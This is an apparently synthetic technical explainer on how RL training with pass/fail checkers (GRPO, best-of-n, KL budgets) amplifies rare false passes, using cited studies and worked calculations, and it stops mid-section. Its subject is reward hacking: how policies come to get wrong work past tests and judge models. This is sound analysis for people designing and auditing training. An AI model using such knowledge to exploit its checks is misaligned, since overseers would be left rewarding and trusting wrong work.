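# Pass/fail checks under optimization: how training finds a checker's errors

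## What a pass/fail gate does in training, and which error rate matters

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output and samples one. Developers usually train the model first to predict existing text. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, each output receives a score called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For mathematics and programming, the reward commonly comes from an automatic pass/fail check. The check may compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or use another language model to judge the output.

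A gate is a check that decides whether an output can earn reward. Nearly all gates make mistakes, such as when a test suite misses a bug or a judge accepts a confident but wrong argument. A gate's error rate on ordinary outputs may be a poor guide to its error rate on outputs from a model that has been rewarded for weeks for passing it.

### The training loop

The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and the model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy samples a group of outputs for each prompt, and the gate passes or fails each output. An update then raises the probability of the outputs that did better than the rest of their group, and the updated policy samples the next group. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a run with 16 outputs per question, 32 questions per step and 10,400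 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs. Runs have grown since. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American AI company Reflection reports sampling more than 100 million outputs over four weeks. At that volume, people read at most a small fraction of the outputs the gate accepts.

DeepSeek's run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the laboratory's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An update needs a baseline, some estimate of the reward to expect on a given prompt, because a pass on an easy question is no news and a pass on a hard one is. The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a second network of about the policy's size to supply that estimate. GRPO drops the second network and takes the group's average reward instead. For output i with reward R_i, the quantity that drives the update is the advantage:

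A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage's size. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and 4 of 16 outputs pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If 12 of the 16 pass, each pass gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. If all 16 pass, or none does, the rewards are identical and the group contributes nothing. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule that when a share p of the outputs passes, each pass gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). GRPO also subtracts a penalty for KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved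 from those of the starting policy.

### From verdict to reward

In the simplest setup, the reward is the checker's pass/fail verdict. *DeepSeek-R1* comes close, adding a formatting reward to an accuracy reward based on answer matching and test cases. DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. *Orchard* (2026), a framework for training software agents, starts from a reward of 1 that an agent earns only if its final patch passes a hidden test suite.

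Developers sometimes add a quality score and give it only to outputs that pass. In *H$^2$R* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning, a wrong final answer gets 0 and a right one gets 0.6 + 0.4 · min(1, s/4), where s scores the intermediate reasoning. *H$^2$R* also tested giving some or all of the reasoning score to wrong answers. On a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy was 45.65% with the strict gate, 41.30% with a softened one and 39.13% with none. The hacking measure, which is the share of incorrect responses with a high reasoning score, was 0%, 18.7% and 34.2% respectively. These results are decent evidence for gating but weaker evidence that the gate itself is sound, because the hacking measure appears to use the same answer check to decide which responses are incorrect, and so would miss wrong solutions that the check had accepted.

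*StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, uses the same structure, multiplying the credit for matching reasoning steps by the correctness of the final answer. A wrong answer earns only a small credit for formatting. OpenAI applied a softer version to safety in GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation earns no reward however helpful the text is, and a borderline output keeps part of its reward.

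Gates can also be used in series. In Beam's training, a submission that passed its tests went to a judge model, and it earned zero if the judge classified it as a hack. For counting errors, such a pair is a single gate, and a bad output has to pass both checks.

### Why training cannot separate two outputs that both pass

A correct program and a faulty one whose fault the tests miss both earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage and the update reinforces them equally. Nothing else in the algorithm can distinguish them. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) explain in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when the reward is the verdict, training maximizes the probability of acceptance, averaged over prompts. A policy that passes 80% of the time with correct work therefore has the same value as one that passes 80% of the time with half of its accepted work wrong. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of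 Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this loss of information as compression, in which an evaluator can put behaviours as different as a valid proof and a fabricated argument into the same class.

Mroueh shows that, in an idealized case where the algorithm can set the probability of each output freely, the best policy under GRPO's objective is the starting policy with every passing output scaled up by one common factor and every failing output scaled down by another. Say that on some prompt the starting policy gives a correct answer 20% of the time, a wrong answer that passes 1% of the time, and a failing answer otherwise. If training lifts the pass rate from 21% to 97%, the 20-to-1 ratio of correct answers to wrong answers that pass stays the same, so the wrong answer rises from 1% to 4.6%, even though training did not favour it over correct answers. In a real network,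 a change that favours one output also favours similar ones, and Moya and colleagues show that the ratio can then drift either way.

Better logging of the training run does not solve this problem. Moya and colleagues prove that even a record of every prompt, output, verdict, probability and gradient has the same statistical distribution whether all the accepted outputs are correct or some are not. The result assumes a gate that never rejects a good output and a monitor that has no information about correctness beyond the gate's verdicts. In practice, it makes sense to relax the second assumption by having an expert read a sample of accepted outputs, because the expert brings in information from outside the loop.

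A quality score distinguishes between passing outputs, but only by what it measures. *Orchard* adds a judge's score of the agent's working process because passing tests cannot separate a robust fix from a lucky one. When the gate passes a wrong output, however, the extra score can compound the error. Under the *H$^2$R* formula, a wrong solution that passes the answer check with a full reasoning score earns 1.0, while a correct solution with a quarter of that score earns 0.7.

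### False passes and false blocks

A false pass is a bad output that the gate accepts. A false block is a good output that it rejects. Most papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but which error each term names depends on what the gate looks for. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, treats acceptance as the positive result, so a false pass is a false positive. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a judge scores from 0 to 10 how strongly a response shows cheating. Cheating is the positive result there, so a false pass is a false negative. Copying a rate from one kind of paper to the other under the same name therefore reverses the two errors.

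| Plain name | If the gate verifies correctness | If the gate detects badness |
|---|---|---|
| False pass | false positive | false negative |
| False block | false negative | false positive |
| False-pass rate, r: share of bad outputs accepted | 1 − specificity | 1 − sensitivity |
| Share of good outputs accepted, t | sensitivity, or recall | specificity |
| Bad share among passes, q | 1 − precision | 1 − negative predictive value |

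A false pass rewards bad work, whereas a false block withholds reward from good work and mostly slows learning. Gates also differ in which error they make at a higher rate. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where a rule-based checker blocked 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier passed 33.6% of wrong answers and blocked 16.2% of correct ones.

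### Three numbers that go by the name of error rate

People who build a gate normally test it on a fixed set of labelled outputs and report how often it erred. That error rate depends on the test set as well as the gate. The false-pass rate on the current policy's outputs is a separate measure, and it can change during training even if the gate doesn't. A third measure is the bad share among passes, which is the fraction of rewarded outputs that should have earned nothing.

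A verifier's false-pass rate can depend heavily on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models check one another's solutions. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong answer, so the gap was not simply due to the stronger model facing different questions. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models contradict themselves in ways a verifier can spot, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument.

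This compares different models, not one model at different points in training, and Gupta and Joshi note that no one has yet directly measured the corresponding shift in reinforcement learning. The pattern also appears in other fields. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, cites a verifier whose accuracy differed by eight points between real and simulated video of the same tasks. Doctors call this pattern the spectrum effect. A test developed on high-risk patients typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity in a low-risk population (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016, *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*).

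Even if the false-pass rate did stay put, the bad share among passes would not. Let a be the share of the policy's outputs that are good. A fraction t of the good outputs passes, which contributes t·a to the passes, and a fraction r of the bad ones passes, which contributes r(1 − a). So

q = r(1 − a) / (r(1 − a) + t·a)

If a gate accepts 2% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones (r = 0.02, t = 0.95), the share of passing outputs that are bad, q, depends on how often the policy is right. When the policy is right 90% of the time, 8,550 good outputs and 20 bad ones pass out of 10,000, so q is about 0.2%. When it is right 10% of the time, 950 good outputs and 180 bad ones pass, so q is about 16%. When it is right about 2% of the time, half of the outputs that pass are bad. The same arithmetic applies in medical statistics, where *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives the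 standard warning that the meaning of a positive result depends on how common the disease is.

Of the gate's two rates, r is the one worth improving here. At a = 0.1, halving r to 0.01 lowers q from 16% to about 9%, while raising t to 1 lowers it only to 15%. A stricter gate can even raise q if it rejects many good outputs. If t falls to 0.5 and r stays at 0.02, q rises to 26%.

The distinction between r and q also explains why two seemingly contradictory findings are compatible. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 solutions per task from various models on a set of short programming problems, kept those that passed the original unit tests, and ran them through a much larger suite. Weaker models had a larger share of faulty solutions among their passes. Zhou and colleagues, who used a judging model as the gate instead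 of unit tests, found that stronger models' wrong answers pass more often. The findings would be compatible even if the gates were the same, because Stroebl and colleagues measured q, the share of passes that are wrong, and Zhou and colleagues measured r, the share of wrong answers that pass. With the two false-pass rates from Zhou's experiment and t at 0.95, a weak model that is right half the time would have a q of 25%, and a strong model that is right 90% of the time would have a q of 9%, although the gate is far worse at catching the strong model's mistakes.

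For a gate used in training, the relevant r is the one on the current policy's outputs, and it has to be read together with a. Wan and colleagues make the related point that average accuracy is enough for ranking or filtering outputs produced without access to the score, but a training reward must have no exploitable region, because training on it amounts to a search for inputs where the score is wrong. Moya and colleagues point out that training against a fixed gate can move q in either direction. It falls if the policy mostly learns to do the task, which raises a, and rises if the policy mostly learns to get bad work past the gate, which raises r.

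An average over prompts can also hide which prompts the false passes occur on. The share of good outputs varies from prompt to prompt, and GRPO compares outputs within one prompt. With the 2% gate, a prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time has a pass rate of 86%, and each pass gets an advantage of about 0.4. On a prompt that it solves 10% of the time, each pass gets an advantage of 2.8, and 16% of the passes are false. On a prompt that the policy cannot solve, every pass is false, and a single pass among 16 samples gets an advantage of 3.9, the largest possible in a group of 16.

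## Calculating how sampling and KL budget make rare errors common

The simplest way to optimize against a gate is to draw n outputs for a prompt and keep one that passes. Developers do this to choose an answer at deployment and to build training data. Because the model doesn't change, it is easy to calculate exactly how this affects the share of passing outputs that are bad. Much of the result also applies to reinforcement learning.

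For a given prompt, let g be the probability that a single output of the starting policy is good and passes, and let h be the probability that it is bad and passes. In the previous section's notation, g = t·a and h = r(1 − a), with t, a and r measured on this prompt alone.

### Keeping a random passing sample

If the developer picks at random among the outputs that pass, the kept output is bad with probability h/(g + h), whatever n is. All the passing outputs come from the same distribution, and a random choice among them favours neither kind. A larger n only makes it more likely that there is something to keep. At least one output passes with probability 1 − (1 − g − h)^n, so the chance of ending up with a false pass is

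h/(g + h) × [1 − (1 − g − h)^n]

Over a set of prompts, however, the bad share rises with n. If half the prompts are easy, with g = 0.5 and h = 0.001, and half are hard, with g = h = 0.001, false passes are equally rare on both. With one draw per prompt, half of the easy prompts yield a pass but only 0.2% of the hard ones do, so nearly everything the developer keeps comes from easy prompts, and 0.4% of it is bad. With 1,000 draws, nearly every easy prompt yields a pass, and so do 86% of the hard ones. Half of the passes on hard prompts are false, so the overall bad share rises to about 23%, and it levels off at 25% as n grows further.

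In programming experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, the share of faulty programs rose with the number of attempts. The tasks fell mostly into two groups, easy and hard. Easy tasks pass within a few attempts, so the remaining tasks are hard ones, where more of the passes are false. For the model Llama 3.1 8B, they put 58% of tasks in the easy group, where the model is right 87% of the time, and 42% in the hard group, where it is right 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of the wrong ones. With these values, 16% of the programs that pass on the first attempt are wrong, compared with 42% of those that first pass on the second attempt and 58% of those that first pass on the third.

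This limits what resampling can achieve. In the Llama example, more attempts raise the share of all tasks that end with a correct program from 56% towards 72%, but no higher, because 28% of the passes are wrong even when unlimited attempts give every task a pass. A stronger model that is right more than 72% of the time on its first try therefore beats resampled Llama at any budget. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling.

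The useful number of attempts can also be very small when wrong programs do harm. In the Llama example, the third attempt already has negative expected value if a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, and the second does if the harm is twice as large. In the experiments, with harm at four times the benefit, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared, even though the calculation ignored the cost of computation. Faulty programs increased much more slowly for some models than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

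Mathematics has a similar problem with answers that are right for the wrong reasons. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions step by step after an automatic check had matched the final answer. Drawing more samples and selecting among them with a reward model (a model trained to score outputs) did not significantly reduce the share with flawed reasoning. The most inflated metric was pass@N, as the calculation above would predict, because it counts even a hard problem as solved if any of N samples reaches the right answer by luck or by sound reasoning.

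### Adding a score that favours false passes

A random choice among passes is the mild case. Often the developer ranks the passing outputs by a quality score and keeps the top one, which is best-of-n sampling with a gate in front. Suppose the score ranks every false pass above every honest one. The winner is then a false pass whenever the n draws contain at least one, which happens with probability

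1 − (1 − h)^n

For h = 0.001, this is 9.5% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 1,000. The formula does not contain g, so having more honest passes does not lower the probability. On the easy prompts above, honest passes outnumber false ones by 500 to 1, but the winner at n = 1,000 is still false 63% of the time.

| Draws per prompt | Bad share, easy prompts, random pass | Bad share, easy and hard prompts, random pass | Bad share, easy prompts, score favours false passes |
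|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 7.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 23% | 63% |

A score can easily have this bias. If it measures speed, a program that skips part of the job has an advantage over one that does all of it. Without a gate, best-of-n would select such programs. A gate removes the ones it catches, so the highest-scoring outputs left are the ones it wrongly accepts. In this sense, a hard constraint directs search at the gate's errors. The gate is still useful, since it may have removed 99.9% of the bad programs, but the search for a high score now leads to the remaining 0.1%.

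If the score instead ranks every honest pass above every false one, a false pass wins only when there is no honest pass among the draws. This happens with probability (1 − g)^n − (1 − g − h)^n. On an easy prompt, the probability is about 0.002% by n = 10. On a hard prompt, it climbs to 25% at around 700 draws, then falls towards zero as an honest pass becomes almost certain. Real scores lie between these extremes. As a rough approximation, h can count only the false passes that would outscore the best honest output, since the others lose once n is large.

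### Why the strictest thresholds set the limit

Many gates compute a score and pass any output above a threshold, so the natural response to false passes is to raise the threshold. How much this helps depends on the gate's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots t, the share of good outputs accepted, against the false-pass rate r as the threshold varies. A very strict threshold corresponds to the bottom-left corner, where the gate accepts almost no outputs, good or bad.

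Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, studied best-of-n and rejection sampling as ways of using such a score on a single prompt. Rejection sampling draws outputs until one clears the threshold. They prove that the accuracy of both methods depends only on the ROC curve and on a, the policy's own accuracy. If the curve is concave (it bends downwards throughout), rejection sampling is more accurate for the same average number of draws. The two methods reach the same accuracy in the limit of unlimited draws.

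The limit follows from the formula for the bad share. The accuracy of accepted outputs is t·a / (t·a + r(1 − a)). Divide the top and bottom by r and let the threshold rise until r approaches zero. The ratio t/r then approaches s, the slope of the ROC curve at its bottom-left corner, and the accuracy approaches

s·a / (s·a + 1 − a)

The slope s is how many times more likely a good output is than a bad one to receive the very highest scores. If some good outputs score higher than every bad one, the limit is 100%.

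Consider the gate from the previous section, which accepts 2% of bad outputs and 95% of good ones. With a policy that is right 10% of the time, 16% of its passes are bad. At least three different gates fit that description:

- The ROC curve may run straight from the corner to the point (0.02, 0.95), with a slope of 47.5. Raising the threshold then removes good and bad outputs in equal proportion, and the bad share stays at 16%.
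- Half of the good outputs may score above every bad one. Raising the threshold far enough brings the bad share to zero.
- A handful of bad outputs may have the highest scores of all. Raising the threshold then eventually pushes the bad share towards 100%.

A test at the ordinary threshold gives the same result for all three gates. The third gate has the same fault as the score that favours false passes. Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if the ROC curve is not concave, meaning that over some range, outputs with higher scores are less likely to be correct.

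A developer cannot tell from small trials which kind of gate they have. Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracies observed up to any fixed n are compatible, to within an arbitrarily small error, with a limit of either 0% or 100%. Assuming the accuracy curve is concave rules out 0% but not 100%. They also saw the problem when they used language models to score answers to school mathematics questions. On one question, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for different verifiers up to n = 3 and then diverged. On the full question set, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion at low n but fell behind at higher n.

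So a successful pilot at n = 4 is weak evidence of how the checker will perform at n = 1,000. Measuring the slope directly takes many labelled bad outputs, because few of them fall in the part of the curve that matters. At a false-pass rate of 0.1%, a test set with 1,000 bad outputs contains one false pass on average. The curve also applies to only one prompt and one policy, and the policy's chance of producing a good output matters as much as the slope. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis by combining the ROC curve with a measure of how well the generator covers the outputs worth finding.

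### The price of a false pass in nats

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and developers often limit the change by setting a budget for the KL divergence from the starting policy. The KL divergence is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the trained policy's outputs. Even a small budget can allow rare errors to become common.

Suppose false passes have probability h on some prompt and training raises this to p. The cheapest way to do it is to multiply the probability of every false pass by p/h and that of every other output by (1 − p)/(1 − h). Any reshuffling within either group adds to the divergence and does nothing for p. The cost is therefore at least

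p ln(p/h) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − h))

Raising an error's share of the outputs on a prompt from h = 0.001 to p = 0.5 takes about 2.8 nats of KL divergence, and starting from h = 0.000001 takes about 6.2. Making the error a thousand times rarer adds only about 3.5 nats because the KL divergence required grows with the logarithm of 1/h. With a budget of 10 nats, an error that starts at one in a million can reach about three-quarters of the outputs on its prompt.

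For best-of-n, the standard formula for the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n nats, which gives 3.6 at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. In *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound and that the gap can be large. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the scores have no ties and every output is so improbable that the n draws rarely repeat one. Long texts with a finely graded score come close to meeting these conditions, but pass/fail verdicts constantly produce ties.

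If the developer keeps a random pass from 1,000 draws (or a random failure when nothing passes), the divergence for the two kinds of prompt used earlier is 0.7 nats on an easy prompt and 5.0 on a hard one. The average is 2.8, against a bound of 5.9. The average over prompts can therefore be modest even when the policy has moved a long way on the hard prompts, where the false passes are.

Best-of-n is also an inefficient way to reach a particular false pass. Even with a score that favours the error, raising its probability from h = 0.001 to 50% takes 693 draws, and the KL bound is 5.5 nats, twice the minimum. At h = 0.000001, it takes about 693,000 draws and the bound is 12.4 nats, again twice the minimum. The extra divergence arises because best-of-n makes higher-scoring outputs more likely in general, whereas training could in principle raise the probability of the false pass alone.

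### What learned scores showed about KL budgets

The best-known measurements of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied learned scores instead of pass/fail checks. Human judgments are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, so the researchers replaced them with scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used preference labels from this model to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold model's score.

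The gold score rose at first and then fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the curves fitted

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. For best-of-n the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and past that point more optimization makes the outputs worse. The best-of-n formula passed a good test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

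They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable gain, and concluded that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. In their runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. They noted that a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. The 2.8 nats calculated above for a false pass that starts at one in a thousand is an example.

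Later work has mostly confirmed the shape of these curves and explained more of it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference data, with no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. They prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, the gain in true reward is at most

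σ √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, σ is the spread of the true reward, and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt (not the p used above). Once K exceeds the logarithmic term, a larger budget cannot raise this ceiling, and the policy may fit the proxy's mistakes. Increasing the useful budget by one nat requires about 2.7 times as much data. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

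A gate trained on labelled outputs probably faces a similar limit, although the theorem covers comparisons between pairs of outputs, not pass/fail labels. The smooth rise and fall is less likely to carry over. Optimization gradually picks up a learned score's many small errors, but a gate with one rare, valuable error may show no harm until the search reaches it.

A developer can also calculate the number of samples at which best-of-n becomes harmful, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the n at which the expected true reward stops rising. This requires the true reward at each percentile of the proxy score, so the developer needs trusted labels, including for the highest-scoring outputs. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the scores of unfamiliar outputs, and in its experiments this keeps results improving as n grows.

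*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a less encouraging result in robotics, using a verifier that predicts safety and task scores for candidate robot actions. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose scores were too high. With N fixed at 75, choosing candidates at random with a preference for high scores worked modestly better than always taking the top one. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of verifier error.

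### The best policy under a pass/fail reward

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy. The policy that maximizes it has a simple form. As Beirami and colleagues write it, each output's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). For a pass/fail reward, every pass therefore gets the same factor, e^(1/β), and every failure gets a factor of 1. The new probabilities are

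- good passes: g·e^(1/β) / Z
- false passes: h·e^(1/β) / Z

with Z = 1 + (g + h)(e^(1/β) − 1), which makes everything sum to 1. As with GRPO in the previous section and random selection above, the common factor leaves the bad share on each prompt at h/(g + h), whatever β is.

The trouble again comes from the prompts where honest passes are scarce. Take a reward weight 1/β of 7, so that e^(1/β) is about 1,097, and add a third kind of prompt that the policy cannot solve at all:

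| Prompt | Good passes before | False passes before | Good passes after | False passes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 0.1% | 99.7% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 0.1% | 0.1% | 34% | 34% |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 52% |

On the unsolvable prompt, false passes rise from one in a thousand outputs to about half, at a KL divergence of 2.9 nats. With equal numbers of the three kinds of prompt, false passes rise from 0.6% to 39% of all passes, although their share of the passes on each prompt does not change. False passes make up half of the outputs on an unsolvable prompt when the reward weight 1/β equals ln((1 − h)/h), where h is their starting rate. That is 6.9 for h = 0.001 and 13.8 for h = 0.000001, so making the error a thousand times rarer only doubles the weight needed.

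GRPO favors passing answers more strongly than this for the same β, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group. In Mroueh's idealized analysis, the exponent 1/β becomes 1/(β√(p(1 − p) + ε)), where p is now the pass rate after the previous round and ε is a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. The square root is never much more than one half, so the exponent is about 2/β or more. With 1/β = 7, the false-pass rate on the unsolvable prompt would be over 99% instead of 52%. Mroueh proves that the pass rate converges to a value above its starting point, and Gupta and Joshi note that the proof applies to whatever the verifier accepts, including false passes.

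As β approaches zero, the best policy produces only passing outputs, in their original proportions. Dorner and colleagues point out that rejection sampling gives exactly this distribution, and suggest that the slope of the ROC curve may therefore also limit what reinforcement learning can achieve with a fixed verifier. Sampling can also approximate the best policy at larger values of β. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a method that draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to e^(reward/λ), and proves that the result approaches the KL-regularized optimum with β = λ, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

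These calculations describe the optimum over all possible policies. A real network may end training far from it, so the figures in the table show what the objective favours and are not forecasts for a particular run.

### The odds of finding a false pass

Training on sampled outputs can reward a false pass only after the policy has produced one. If each sample has an average probability h of being a false pass, a run of N samples contains at least one with probability 1 − (1 − h)^N, or roughly 1 − e^(−Nh).

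A small run might sample 16 outputs for each of 8,000 prompts, or 128,000 in total. At h = 0.00001, the run will contain 1.28 false passes on average and has a 72% chance of containing at least one. A developer who reads 1,000 outputs from the same policy beforehand has a 1% chance of seeing one. The chance of at least one false pass reaches 95% when N·h is about 3. DeepSeek's run of about 5.3 million outputs would therefore very probably contain any kind of false pass with an average probability above 6 in 10 million.

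If the run samples every prompt equally often, the chance of finding a false pass is about the same whether false passes are spread evenly or concentrated on a few prompts. Concentration raises it slightly, if anything. The larger uncertainty is in h, which changes as the policy does. It falls if the policy learns to solve the tasks properly and rises if outputs that resemble the false pass also earn rewards. An estimate from the starting policy is therefore most reliable early in a run.

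Making an error rarer greatly increases the number of samples needed to find it, but only modestly increases the KL divergence needed to make it common. When h falls from 0.001 to 0.000001, the number of draws needed for an even chance of finding the error rises from about 700 to about 700,000, while the minimum KL divergence needed to raise its probability to 50% rises only from 2.8 to 6.2 nats. A KL budget loose enough for useful learning will therefore often be loose enough to make the false pass common too. Very rare errors stay out of small runs mostly because they are never sampled, and that protection disappears with scale. At h = 0.000001, a run of 128,000 samples has a 12% chance of containing the error, and a run of 5.3 million has a 99.5% chance.

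## Predicting whether training will reinforce false passes

A run that samples enough outputs will almost certainly produce a false pass. Whether training then makes false passes more common depends largely on whether the checker's errors are random or systematic. If the errors are random, the checker accepts every bad output with the same probability, whatever it contains, so the policy can't learn to make bad outputs more likely to pass. A systematic error depends on a property of the output, such as its format or a particular phrase, which the policy can learn to produce.

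### Random errors

As before, good outputs pass with probability t and bad ones with probability r. In a large group where a share p passes, the GRPO advantages of a pass and a failure differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The average advantage of a good output therefore exceeds that of a bad one by

(t − r) / √(p(1 − p)) = J / √(p(1 − p))

where J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-block rate. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect gate and 0 for a gate whose verdicts have nothing to do with quality. A bad output has an expected reward of r and a good one r + J. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the common r, and what remains is a weaker version of the correct signal. For the two mathematics checkers compared in the first section, J is 0.90 for the rule-based one and 0.50 for the language model.

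In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies over a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, the share of good outputs on a prompt, a, changes at a rate proportional to J·a²(1 − a)²/√(p(1 − p)). Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves. If J is positive, errors slow learning but do not change its final result.

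They tested this by training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The figures after training are averages over five runs:

| J | False-pass rate | False-block rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |
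| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The prediction about the sign of J held up well. The prediction about the endpoint is harder to judge because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones were still behind. Rad and colleagues also show that the endpoint prediction fails under a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the pull towards the starting policy balances the reward signal. A smaller J moves that balance closer to the starting policy, so longer training does not close the gap.

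At J = 0.3, false passes did more damage than false blocks, and the formula suggests why. For a policy that is right 12.8% of the time, the gate that blocks 70% of good outputs has a pass rate of about 4%, while the gate that accepts 70% of bad ones has a pass rate of about 74%. Passes are rarer under the first gate, so each one gets more weight. In groups of eight, the size used in the experiment, the advantage gap between good and bad outputs is about 0.75 under the first gate and 0.60 under the second. Once the policy is right most of the time, the second gate has the larger gap.

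J is only a rough guide, even when errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% flipped (J = 0.2), Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was higher, at 0.4.

The derivation also assumes that the gate errs independently on each output. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier noise models share this assumption. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on the eight outputs for one prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. Correlation can make errors less harmful. In another study they cite, flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, whereas flipping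 10% of individual outputs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### When the same false pass earns reward every time

Real pass/fail checks seldom make random errors. If a test suite accepts a wrong program, it accepts that program every time the policy writes it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, calls this a standing reward for a specific wrong program. The errors therefore do not average out, and J does not show which bad outputs pass.

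Moya and colleagues derive a condition for the bad share among passes, q, to grow. They assume a fixed gate that never blocks good outputs, and a policy that follows the exact gradient of the acceptance probability p in very small steps. They divide outputs into good passes, false passes and rejects. For each group there is a direction in the space of the model's parameters that raises the log-probability of the group fastest. Call these directions G, F and N respectively. The log-odds of false to good passes then change at the rate

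p(1 − p) × ( (F − G)·(G − N) + q‖F − G‖² )

and q grows whenever the large bracket is positive.

Moya and colleagues call the second term "hack bias". Every accepted output pulls the update towards itself, and a fraction q of that pull comes from false passes. The term is never negative, and it grows as false passes become more common, so an increase in false passes tends to lead to further increases. It is also larger when false passes differ more from true ones, because an update can then favour one kind without favouring the other.

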